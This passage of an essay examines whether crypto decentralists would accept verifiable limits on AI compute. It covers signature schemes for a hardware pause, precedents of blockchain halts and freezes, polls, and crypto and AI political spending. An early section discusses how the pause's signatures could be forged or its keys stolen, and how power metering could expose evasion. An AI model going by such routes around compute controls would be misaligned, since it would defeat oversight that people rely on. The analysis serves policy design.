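Faster proofs have made it easier in 2026 to verify what AI systems are doing. The rush in December to adopt post-quantum cryptography was less reassuring for schemes that rely on digital signatures, such as Buterin's hardware pause.

Cryptographers measure the strength of a signature in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. The people with the most reason to forge the signatures during a pause would also own a lot of chips. Suppose 10,000 chips could each try 10 billion possibilities a second. They would need about 100 million billion years to break a strength of 128 bits, but only about two days if somebody found a mathematical shortcut that halved the strength to 64 bits.

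The rule that all three bodies must sign gives less protection against forgery than it seems to. A forger would have to fake three signatures if all three bodies stopped signing, but only one if a single body objected, because the other two signatures would still be genuine. A single body's power to stop the machines therefore depends on how hard its own signature is to forge.

One remedy is for each body to sign every message twice, using two methods that rest on unrelated mathematics. The trusted chip would require both signatures, so a shortcut against one method wouldn't be enough. Signing twice adds almost no work when it happens once a week, but makers would have to build it in from the start, because changing the method later means updating software on millions of chips whose owners may not cooperate.

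A thief could also get around the mathematics by stealing a private key or finding a mistake in the code that checks the signatures. AI has become good at finding such mistakes. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The trusted chip's program could be short enough to verify formally, which would be much harder for a flexHEG. The three bodies would have to protect their keys on ordinary premises with ordinary staff, and might do best to keep them on machines that never connect to the internet.

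If all this failed, a trusted power meter would still make it hard to hide a data center's use of a forged signature during a pause. The chips are supposed to stop, and 100,000 H200s at full load draw roughly 60 megawatts. Inspectors could notice that without Kimpson's software, but they would need to know where the data center was and have a meter on its power supply before the pause began.

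## What crypto networks did when asked to stop

Even a pause that works technically needs people to accept it. The best evidence on whether decentralists would accept one comes from emergencies on their own networks, most of which began with a theft. Operators can respond by halting the network, refusing to process the thief's transactions, or adopting new software that moves the money back, but enough of them have to act together. On older networks the operators are miners, who use computing power to compete to add blocks. On most newer ones they are validators, who put up a deposit of coins called a stake. If some operators keep running the old software after others switch, the network can split in two, which is called a fork.

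### The DAO and the Ethereum fork

The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, held about 11.5 million ether in June 2016, roughly a seventh of all ether. A member who wanted to leave could call the "split" function, which moved the member's share into an offshoot fund and only then reduced the member's balance. On 17 June an attacker made "split" call itself repeatedly before reducing the balance, and so collected the same share many times. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, told users the same day that the attacker couldn't withdraw the ether yet, because the offshoot's rules locked it for about four weeks.

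That gave people time to argue. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) asked for views on a soft fork, in which miners would refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. Developers dropped the idea within days, after researchers showed that attackers could exploit it to clog the network almost for free. The alternative was a hard fork, which would change the record. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, nor "any other single entity" could make that decision.

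An informal online poll weighted votes by the amount of ether each voter held, and Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87 percent in favor of the fork. The votes represented only a small fraction of all ether, and many voters were presumably trying to get their own money back. The developers also lobbied for the fork, according to Fortune (2016).

On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract that would repay The DAO's members, and left every other balance unchanged. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) reported that roughly 85 percent of miners had switched to the new chain. He also told users who preferred the old chain which setting would keep them on it.

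Some of them stayed on the old chain, which they named Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, they promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". On their chain the thief kept the stolen coins. No one had to give up coins to leave, because everyone who had owned ether before the fork now had the same number on both chains. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, wrote that the foundation would support the new chain but had never opposed other people running their own. Ethereum Classic is still running ten years later, though on only about 500 computers.

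The rescue of The DAO's investors has not led to others on Ethereum so far, though many critics feared it would. In 2018, ether holders voted against restoring about 514,000 ether that a software bug had locked up. That ether belonged to the owners of a few hundred wallets, whereas The DAO had more than 18,000 investors.

### BNB Chain's halt

Stopping BNB Chain, a network closely tied to the exchange Binance, required persuading far fewer people. On 6 October 2022 an attacker used a forged proof to make a bridge, a program that moves coins between networks, pay out 2 million BNB, worth roughly $570 million according to CoinDesk (2022). Changpeng Zhao, then Binance's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by Fortune (2022) that "we have asked all validators to temporarily suspend" the network.

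BNB Chain (2022) apologized and conceded that "decentralized chains are not designed to be stopped". To halt the network, it had contacted validators one by one. Only 26 were active, but they were in different time zones, which delayed the halt. According to The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million*, the hacker had already moved $127 million to other networks, but nearly $429 million had not been moved off BNB Chain.

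Nobody voted on the BNB Chain halt, which affected every user, including those with no connection to the theft. But it was over by the next day, and few users can have believed that the chain was independent of Binance. The team promised votes on whether to freeze the hacked funds and how to cover the remaining losses. It also promised to add validators to make the network more decentralized, which would make any future halt slower.

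### Sui's freeze and the vote that followed

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui network. Validators coordinated with the Sui Foundation and changed a settings file so that their computers would reject transactions from the attacker's accounts. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with about two thirds of the stake, so validators with a little over a third can block one. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* describes how the validators froze roughly $160 million this way without a vote.

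Mysten Labs, the company that created Sui, then proposed code that would let a chosen "recovery" transaction skip the signature check, so validators could take the money back. It withdrew the proposal within hours because of a backlash. A week later, validators with 90.9 percent of the stake approved much the same thing, and less than 1 percent voted against, according to the crypto news site The Defiant.

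Several things had changed that week. The Sui Foundation published rules for a vote that required votes for or against from more than half of the stake, and it excluded its own stake from the count. People who had lent their coins to a validator could move them to one who would vote as they wished. The new code would work only for two transactions specified in advance. The recovered money would go into a wallet that needed four of six signatures, with two keys each for Cetus, the foundation and an outside auditor. It is impossible to say which of these changes mattered most, and the promise that all the victims would get their money back must have helped. Still, this is the clearest case of the same community rejecting a power and then accepting a narrower version of it.

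The vote didn't settle the complaint about the earlier freeze. The foundation said it can't block transactions or control validators. Blockworks noted that each validator needs a bond of 30 million SUI, then worth about $114 million, and might not feel free to ignore a strong suggestion from the foundation. Marc Zeller, who led governance work at the lending service Aave, wrote that Aave would never operate on Sui.

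### Arbitrum's emergency council

Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum. Holders of its ARB token elect a 12-person Security Council to handle emergencies, and any nine members can change the network's core programs immediately. On 18 April 2026, an attacker stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues a token backed by ether. Late on 20 April, New York time, the council froze 30,766 ether of the stolen funds, worth about $71 million (The Block, *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, 2026). Law enforcement had supplied information about the thief's identity, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*.

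The council temporarily changed a program on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, to send a message as if it came from the thief's account. That message moved the ether to an address where only a vote of ARB holders can release it. The same transaction then restored the original program.

In the forum thread *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), nearly everyone thanked the council, but several of them were also uneasy about its power. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any account on Arbitrum, and that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen money. He asked for a defined scope and an expiry date. Another member wrote that "we got lucky this time the intent was honest" and wanted published criteria for using the power.

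In a preliminary vote, about 91 percent supported releasing the frozen ether to KelpDAO's victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*. But on 1 May, lawyers served a restraining notice on behalf of people who also claimed the ether because they held old terrorism judgments against North Korea, which investigators blamed for the theft. Some delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, worried that they could be personally liable, and at least one abstained for that reason. A week later, a federal court allowed a vote on moving the ether to Aave LLC, a company in the recovery effort. Aave Labs, KelpDAO, LayerZero and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, told voters that the restraint would still apply after the transfer and that the court had yet to decide who should get the ether.

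Courts could do little about the ether while the thief held it, but once the council had frozen it, a judge could give orders to the people in charge. Any body with the power to stop AI chips should expect similar orders from the courts of the country where it is based.

### Freezing first and voting later

| Network | Time from theft to stop | Share of stolen money caught | Who made the decision |
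|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 2016 | 33 days | Nearly all, on the new chain | Developers and miners, after a poll |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | Hours | About 77 percent | Binance, BNB Chain's team and 26 validators |
| Sui, 2025 | Hours | About 73 percent | Validators, with the foundation |
| Arbitrum, 2026 | Two days | About 24 percent | At least nine of 12 elected members |

Ethereum was the only case in which wide consultation came before the decisive step. The consultation took more than a month, and Ethereum's users had that much time only because The DAO's rules had already locked up the money. Sui's validators and Arbitrum's council froze the money before the votes there took place. Votes seem to work well for deciding what to do after a stop, but they seem to be a poor way to order one in time.

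Stops were also easier to accept when they moved only the disputed money, as the Ethereum fork, the Sui recovery and the Arbitrum freeze did. On 30 August 2026, by contrast, validators on Cronos, a network backed by the exchange Crypto.com, discarded 11,000 blocks to undo a $74 million theft, erasing nearly two hours of everybody's transactions (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*). Daodu thinks Bitcoin and Ethereum couldn't do the same. Both have far more independent operators to persuade, so the networks closest to the decentralist ideal are also the hardest to stop.

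Arbitrum's special function existed for only one transaction, but this offered limited protection because the council could add it again whenever nine members agreed. It did so on 30 October 2026, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written report. Hardly anyone defended the thief, and objections to these stops mostly concerned the power that remained afterwards or the influence of unelected people.

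### When the losses fall on outsiders

Most of these stops protected the network's own members, or at least its reputation with them, so self-interest may explain more than principle does. Zeller had ruled out Sui because its validators could freeze money. A year later, Aave Labs, which develops the Aave service, was helping to lead the effort to get Arbitrum's frozen ether to victims, including Aave users. Zeller and the company are separate, so neither was being hypocritical, but the contrast shows that a freeze looks much more attractive to the people it would repay.

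The theft that led to Arbitrum's second freeze was a better test. On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar tokens, froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes. The hackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all the losses, so Arbitrum's members had little of their own at risk. The council still acted within a day, freezing ether and ARB worth about $31 million. But much of that was ARB, and a thief selling 75 million ARB would have hurt its other holders.

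The operators of THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains, made the opposite choice. A bug had halted swaps on 31 October, which also interrupted the laundering of stolen money. On 3 November the operators voted to restore swaps in bitcoin, ether and five other assets, although the FBI and outside analysts had warned that this would help North Korea launder what it had stolen from exchanges, according to Basis Desk's *THORChain Resumes Swaps Amid North Korea Scrutiny* (2026). The operators could have voted to keep the network stopped, but they restarted it at other people's expense. Supporters of a neutral network can argue that operators who block one user will soon have to block others. This is one case, and the report of it is also AI-written, but it resembles the AI problem more closely than the rescues do, because the people a dangerous AI would harm are mostly not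 the people running it.

### A limit that nobody can leave

The analogy between these cases and AI is weakest on the right to leave. About 15 percent of miners didn't follow Ethereum's fork in 2016, and the other 85 percent still got the change they wanted. Each group could have its own chain because copying a ledger takes almost no effort, and activity on one chain didn't harm the other. Holdouts from a hardware pause would be far more dangerous, because they could use their machines to build the system that everyone else had stopped to avoid.

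Being able to leave gives members of a network a reason to tolerate decisions they dislike. Ordinary changes to Arbitrum take effect only after a delay, so people who object have time to withdraw their money, and someone who distrusts the Security Council can use another network. Emergency actions skip the delay, which is probably one reason they cause so much more unease than ordinary upgrades. A worldwide limit on chips would be closer to an emergency action that applied to every network at once. A country might withdraw from the agreement, but a person who disagreed with it couldn't switch to an alternative. Decentralists' acceptance of stops they can leave is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept this one.

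Arbitrum's freeze and Buterin's hardware pause also have different defaults. Arbitrum keeps running if four members refuse to sign a freeze, whereas under Buterin's pause the machines stop if one body refuses to sign. Decentralists have plenty of experience with systems that run unless enough people sign to stop them, but almost none with systems that need a signature to keep running.

When crypto communities have stopped, it has also mostly been after a publicly recorded loss. An AI pause would have to begin with a warning, before the worst had happened, and the precedent for that is discouraging. In late May 2016, three researchers called for a temporary moratorium on The DAO because of flaws in its voting rules. The moratorium was not in force when an attacker exploited a different flaw three weeks later.

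## What surveys, donations and lobbying show

Most people who own crypto have never run a validator or voted on a freeze, so network emergencies reveal little about their views. Nobody seems to have polled crypto holders or developers on whether they side with e/acc or d/acc, or whether they would accept a worldwide limit on AI. Pollsters have asked the general public about AI's progress, and crypto traders about AI as a trading tool. Political donations are easier to trace than opinions because American political committees must name most of their donors.

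### A public that wants AI to slow down

The Associated Press and the research center NORC polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives 63 percent for February, with 2 percent answering "too slowly".

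Few Americans share e/acc's wish for faster AI. More may share its dislike of oversight, since someone who thinks the pace is about right could also want the government to stay out. And people who think AI is moving too fast aren't necessarily worried about extinction. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Decentralists can also take some comfort from the 39 percent who trusted neither party to handle AI well.

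A national poll must be very large to reveal much about crypto owners, because they are a minority of adults. In a survey by the SEC, America's securities regulator, 6.9 percent of adults had bought or sold crypto in the past year. CryptoSlate's *Survey reveals 1 in 5 Americans own crypto* gives a figure of 21 percent, from a Harris poll that an industry association paid for. The figures differ partly because the first counts trading and the second counts ownership, and many people hold coins for years without trading.

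By the SEC's figure, about 148 of the people in the AP-NORC poll would be recent crypto traders, and the margin of error for a group that small would be about 11 points. Committed decentralists are rarer still. Only 23.9 percent of recent traders had used a self-hosted wallet, in which owners keep their private keys themselves and don't have to trust an exchange. If that is a rough sign of decentralist convictions, the poll would have reached

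2,140 × 0.069 × 0.239 ≈ 35 people.

To interview 400 of them, a pollster would have to contact about 24,000 adults. The SEC also found that half of current owners said they knew "a little" or less about crypto, so many have probably never heard of e/acc or d/acc. Polling developers at a conference would be much cheaper, but the answers would depend on the conference.

### Polls with a stake in the answer

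The crypto investment company DCG paid for a Harris poll of 2,036 American adults in April 2025. DCG reported that 77 percent saw decentralized AI as more beneficial to society than centralized AI, and that 56 percent of voters preferred it. Respondents chose between two unnamed descriptions, so the results depend heavily on the wording. DCG's press release describes decentralized AI as a way to "democratize access, enhance transparency, and ensure privacy". If respondents read anything like that, it is a little surprising that only 56 percent of voters preferred decentralized AI.

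DCG also reported that 59 percent agreed that AI is becoming as essential as the internet and should therefore be open to the public without heavy regulation. Someone who accepts the first half of that statement and rejects the second has no good way to answer. None of the results in the release concern catastrophic risk or how much harder it is to switch off a system with no owner. DCG and its subsidiary Yuma own TAO, the Bittensor network's token, and would profit if decentralized AI caught on.

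In May 2026 Harris polled 1,874 registered voters for DCG and found that 39 percent were confident that AI developers use personal data responsibly (DCG, 2026). Sixty percent wanted Congress to pass clear rules for digital assets now, even if it had to update them as the technology changed. Investors often object that AI rules will quickly go out of date. Those who cite this poll to support a crypto law will find that objection harder to make.

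MEXC published the results of a survey of 1,036 crypto traders and investors. Of these, 74.1 percent agreed that AI can help traders make better decisions and 6.2 percent disagreed, but far fewer would let it trade for them. These answers are almost no evidence of respondents' views on AI risk, since a person could use a trading bot and still expect superintelligence to be a disaster.

The nearest thing to a poll of Buterin's own circle is a chart of when participants at Zuzalu, a two-month gathering he helped start in Montenegro in spring 2023, expected AI to reach various levels. Buterin reprinted it in 2025 with a caption in which he notes only how much the estimates differ, without giving the number of respondents or the question they answered. The chart shows that participants disagreed about timing before he wrote his first d/acc essay. But they had chosen to spend weeks with others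 interested in crypto and longer lives, and AI has changed enormously since then.

### Counting e/acc's followers

e/acc has no membership list. Anyone can add the label to a profile, sometimes as a joke, and the people who follow Beff Jezos include plenty of his critics.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online arguments about AI, gives some indirect evidence. It used an AI model to label 64,776 posts from communities that are strongly for or against AI, or that host both sides, and 270,871 posts from general AI communities. The model labeled 30.0 percent of posts in the polarized communities as toxic, compared with 4.4 percent in the general ones. The rate was 35.6 percent in pro-AI communities and 29.1 percent in anti-AI ones. In the pro-AI communities, 63.5 percent of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI.

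People can support AI without supporting e/acc. Someone might join a pro-AI community to share pictures and have no opinion about entropy or regulation. The model's errors could explain some of the small gap between the two sides, but not the much larger gap between polarized and general communities. Most discussion of AI happens in places where people are reasonably polite, so anyone who judges the size of each camp by the amount of hostility online will overestimate both.

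### Joke coins and AI safety

Crypto's largest gift to AI safety began as a publicity stunt by the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke coin, who sent Buterin half of all the coins without asking him. In May 2021, when the price was soaring, he gave a large part of them to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other catastrophic risks, and a similar amount to a Covid relief fund in India. Each gift was worth around $1 billion at the market price.

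Nobody could have sold that many coins at that price. Many exchanges on Ethereum work from a pool that holds a coin and dollars (or ether), and their software sets prices so that multiplying the two amounts always gives the same number. Suppose a pool holds 10 trillion coins and $200 million, so that a million coins cost $20. A gift of 50 trillion coins then looks like $1 billion. But selling them all to the pool at once would raise only

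$200 million × 50 ÷ (10 + 50) ≈ $167 million,

because every sale lowers the price of the next. A patient seller can do better if new buyers keep arriving, and in 2021 they did. Buterin has said that he expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for its coins, and that it ended up with about $500 million. The institute's tax filing valued the gift at about $665 million. Even the lower figure would make it one of the largest donations anyone has made to the field.

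Buterin has since distanced himself from the institute. He said it had moved toward cultural and political campaigning, and he worried that spending large sums on coordinated political action could cause a backlash or lead to authoritarian and fragile solutions. The same fear is present throughout d/acc, although in this case the money came from him. In January 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, to support open and secure software and hardware over several years. If that work produces chips whose designs outsiders can inspect, it would also help anyone trying to build a verifiable limit.

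Other crypto holders gave to people who were much more pessimistic about AI risk. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, received about $15.6 million in a crypto token from an anonymous donor and about $4.4 million in ether from Buterin.

Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and the Future of Life Institute, pledged to fund grants each year from 2020 to 2024 worth at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. The low in 2024 was about $2,100, which committed him to $42 million, and he gave about $51 million. Much of that money went to reducing catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so not all of his wealth depends on crypto.

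Sam Bankman-Fried's giving shows the risk of relying on crypto fortunes. His exchange, FTX, backed the Future Fund, which had a goal of giving away between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022, with AI safety among its priorities. The fund had committed about $160 million by September. FTX collapsed in November because it had misused customers' deposits, and some of the organizations expecting grants never received them.

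### How Fairshake's methods moved to AI

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, provided it doesn't give money directly to them or coordinate with them. Fairshake, the crypto industry's largest super PAC, and its affiliates spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in 2024. When Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio who was skeptical of crypto, lost his seat that year, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

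Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, hoped to repeat that success for the AI industry, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, said the firm wanted to support politicians who understood AI's promise, and that bad policies could cause America to lose its economic strength and national security. Leading the Future has also said that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so people who are serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

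The two networks share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and a major source of money, a16z and its founders. Duong (2026), whose employer campaigns for tighter financial regulation, found that they had given $74 million to the main crypto and AI committees. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, and spend heavily in the primaries of whichever party is likely to win the seat. Most of their advertisements are about issues other than crypto or AI. In New York, for example, Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, by linking him to the data company Palantir's work for immigration enforcement.

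Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor who gives mostly to Democrats, objected to these methods and then paid for them again. Sludge (2025) reported that he gave Fairshake $500,000 but broke with it in 2024 over $12 million of advertisements for Brown's opponent. A year later he was helping to fund Leading the Future. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings, lists $500,000 from his firm in October 2025.

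Most of Fairshake's other big donors haven't joined a16z in the fight over AI. Coinbase and Ripple, a crypto payments company, gave Fairshake tens of millions of dollars, but neither is among Leading the Future's largest donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future's network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. These four people supplied about 93 percent of the $80.8 million the network raised.

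That total is also less than the $100 million advertised at the network's launch. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the filings for the network's first months. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees revolted. The filings don't cover everything because an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

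### What $250 million bought

Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million on the 2026 elections, roughly $170 million from crypto and $79 million from AI. The AI total includes spending by Public First, a network that advocates stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

| Network | Main funders | What it wants | Most expensive race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | a16z, Coinbase, Ripple | Lawmakers friendly to crypto | Ohio Senate, against Sherrod Brown | Brown won |
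| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light national rules that override state laws | New York's 12th District, against Bores | Bores lost to another supporter of AI regulation |
| Public First | Anthropic, among others | Stronger AI safeguards | New York's 12th District, for Bores | Bores lost |

Crypto committees spent $64 million trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, far more than the $37.6 million Leading the Future spent on all its races combined. Afterwards, a Fairshake spokesman pointed out that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted the races slightly differently and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. It could have lost every competitive race and still claimed a success rate of 80 percent. About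 half of its money went to candidates who lost.

White sees this as a defeat for the industry, and measured by money it was, but it is harder to say whether voters were rejecting crypto. Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026) described a sweeping win for Democrats, and White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) shows that crypto committees had spent $170.5 million by then, $125.5 million of it to help Republicans. A group that spends mainly on one party will do badly when that party does. Primaries avoid this problem because the candidates belong to the same party, and the crypto committees did better in them. They spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it, nearly two thirds, backed winners.

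The same caution applies to AI. Leading the Future's largest bet in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, but Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by either AI network also lost, including those Public First supported because it wants more regulation. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night. Those votes are better evidence of views on technology than any of the Senate races, although people may vote against a data center because of their electricity bills.

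The June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District came closest to a direct contest over AI policy, since the candidates shared a party. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and groups that favor AI safety spent about $19 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had no big AI money behind him. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future's spending may still have frightened candidates elsewhere, which is how Fairshake has had much of its influence, but that would be very hard to measure.

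Supporters of regulation were also well funded. Curi reported in October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections, more than Leading the Future ultimately spent on its races. But by July, a16z had given $115.5 million to political causes of all kinds, including President Trump's super PAC, and was the largest spender of the election cycle. A donor with the president's attention may affect AI policy more than advertisements in South Carolina do, though filings don't show how much of such a gift was about AI.

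### Crypto money against Leading the Future

Some of the money for Bores came from crypto. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, was the only funder of one of the committees that supported Bores, according to Duong. *Chris Larsen*, a page on another donation tracker, Follow the Crypto, lists $3.5 million he gave in April to a committee called You Can Push Back. This was probably the same committee, since Public First spent about $15 million of the $19 million on Bores's side and $3.5 million would account for most of the rest.

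Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, decided to make political donations over AI after he saw Leading the Future raising money and backing candidates. He told Curi that he didn't want a repeat with AI of 2024, when crypto money had an outsized influence on most candidates' positions. He said the thought of politicians being afraid to speak because a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would go after them moved him to step in. A decentralist could raise the same objection to any concentration of power. Eliosoff has supported candidates of both parties who seem willing to take AI risk seriously.

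Ripple is one of Fairshake's largest donors, but its co-founder has paid to elect someone who regulates AI. Fairshake's donors wanted friendlier crypto laws, so their gifts don't show whether they oppose AI oversight or what they think about superintelligence. The filings are better evidence about individuals. They show that Andreessen and Horowitz were each willing to pay $25 million to keep AI regulation light, and that at least two people with crypto money were willing to pay to make it stronger. The filings can't show how many of the millions of people who own crypto agree with any of these donors.

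Larsen has since gone much further than Buterin. At a summit in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, he called for a halt to training and releasing frontier models until federal oversight is in place. He warned that "the world as we know it could be over in a week" if someone used AI to make a bioweapon. McCormick (2026) reports in *Chris Larsen* that he also wanted an immediate ban on self-improving AI systems and restrictions on open-weight models. Buterin might welcome a halt, but he would want to know who had the power to end it. His position on open weights is closer to Verdon's than to Larsen's.

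## Whether decentralist values allow limits that can be checked

Larsen's halt would in effect let the government decide when training could resume. A decentralist would want to know whether the army had to stop too, and how outsiders could tell. No decentralist text lists everything an acceptable limit on AI would need, but Buterin's essays cover most of the requirements, and his 2020 writing on blockchains explains much of the reasoning.

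### Rules that favor nobody

In *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*, Buterin (2020) argued that a system that makes important decisions for a large and varied group should be credibly neutral, meaning people can easily see, just from its design, that it doesn't favor or penalize anyone in particular. A blockchain that pays 2 ether to anyone who adds a block is credibly neutral, but one that gives Bob 1,000 coins for writing a lot of code isn't, even if Bob deserves them.

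A system has to be fair, and people have to know that everyone else can see it is fair. Otherwise they will worry that the others are about to abandon it. This matters even more for a limit on AI than for a currency, because a country that expects its rivals to cheat has a strong reason to cheat first.

Buterin gives four principles for building such a system. Designers shouldn't write particular people or outcomes into it. They should publish the code and let the public verify that it runs as promised. They should keep it simple, because many adjustable settings make it easier to favor someone unnoticed. And they shouldn't change it often, because whoever changes it knows who will gain from the new version.

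By these standards, a ban on training runs above a fixed amount of compute is better than a ban on training runs that a safety board considers reckless. But a fixed threshold soon goes out of date, as SB-1047's would have, and the fourth rule discourages updating it. I don't think anyone has found a good way around this.

But Buterin also criticizes "neutrality maximalism", the view that if people can't do something in a completely neutral way, they shouldn't do it at all. Communities that think like this solve only the problems that have neutral solutions. Where no such solution exists yet, he would sometimes accept an imperfect one with safeguards against abuse. Every serious proposal for limiting AI falls short of complete neutrality, but a decentralist who follows the 2020 essay can't reject them all for that reason alone.

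### Six conditions

Applied to AI, these texts suggest six conditions:

1. The limit binds everyone equally, including armies. In 2025 Buterin wrote that if people must accept limits, it seems better to limit everyone "on an equal footing", and he wanted a design that made military exemptions difficult.
2. No single party can start it, waive it or extend it. The part about waivers comes from the same essay, which requires three bodies to sign before any machine can run. The rest is an inference from decentralists' distrust of single points of control.
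3. Anyone can check that people are obeying it. This is the second rule of the 2020 essay, which was about money and online platforms.
4. It exposes no private data. The 2020 essay points out that zero-knowledge proofs and blockchains can let the public verify a system while its users' inputs stay private. Extending this to an AI company's code and its customers' conversations is an inference.
5. It leaves personal devices alone. The 2025 essay rules out spy chips and kill switches in consumer laptops.
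6. It ends. The 2025 essay proposes a pause of one to two years. The 2020 essay recommends time limits as a protection against capture, in which a faction takes over a system that should serve everyone. Its example is a payment to developers that fades away unless people explicitly renew it.

All six conditions are based on one man's writing, and he doesn't speak for everyone who uses his network. EtherWorld reports his view that people can support Ethereum while disagreeing with him about AI and many other things. The conditions are still a reasonable test, because a limit that failed most of them would be unlikely to persuade people who distrust central control even more than he does.

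### How the main proposals measure up

| Limit | Binds all, armies included | No single party in control | Anyone can check | Private data safe | Spares personal devices | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Depends who is liable | No end date |
| Export controls | No | No | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | No end date |
| Chip registration | Possible | No, if one government keeps the register | Partly | Partly | Yes, if limited to data centers | No end date |
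| Weekly signature | Yes, for chips with the component | Only against waivers | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Workload verification | Possible | Depends on the agreement | Inspectors only | Mostly | For now | Depends on the agreement |
| Treaty with inspectors | Possible | Mostly | Inspectors only | No | For now | If the text says so |

The weekly signature does best, which is unsurprising because its designer wrote most of the conditions. But it fails part of the second condition, because any one of the signing bodies could start or prolong a pause by refusing to sign. The scheme also partly conflicts with the first rule of credible neutrality because, although it treats every machine alike, it gives three named institutions a power that nobody else has.

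Buterin's proposal to make people liable for damage done with equipment that an AI has hijacked might extend to personal devices. A family with an old laptop could then be sued over an attack it knew nothing about, though lawmakers could exempt households. The proposal has no end date, but that matters less here because liability lets people keep building and applies only after harm occurs. The sixth condition mainly makes sense for emergency measures.

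The third and fourth conditions are hard to meet together. Under the slowdown that AI Frontiers describes, inspectors could question employees about their work and examine the machines by hand. They would learn a great deal, but the public would have to trust their reports. A power meter reveals much less, though outsiders still have to trust whoever installed it. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle satisfy both conditions, but so far they can do only part of what is needed.

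Inspectors from rival countries might be a tolerable substitute. Someone in Brazil who trusts neither Washington nor Beijing could still believe a report that both had signed, since each would gain by exposing the other. That reasoning fails where both governments want the same thing, and both might want to keep inspectors away from their military data centers.

A limit can also do without inspectors or signers. On the day Amodei published his September essay, Gold (2026) asked him in *An open letter to Dario* to support a different law that would require companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold, an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, thinks this would slow AI development. Presumably companies would spend less on training a model if they had to give it away.

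This rule does well on several of the conditions. It names nobody, reveals nothing about customers, and lets anyone look for the published weights. But it doesn't cover models that companies keep for their own use, and governments could still get access to those. A company could stop selling its best model and use it privately, leaving the public with less access than before. If a company did publish a dangerous model, nobody could take it back. So a decentralist could like the rule's form and still find that it made both of the main dangers worse.

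### Export controls and the plan to win first

US export controls keep the most advanced AI chips from China while American companies buy as many as they can afford. Buterin sums up the philosophy behind such controls as "we trust our side, but not the other side". The controls also fail the Golden Rule test he later applied to Plan C. If every country denied chips to the countries it distrusted and kept building at home, there would be an arms race and supply chains would be worse.

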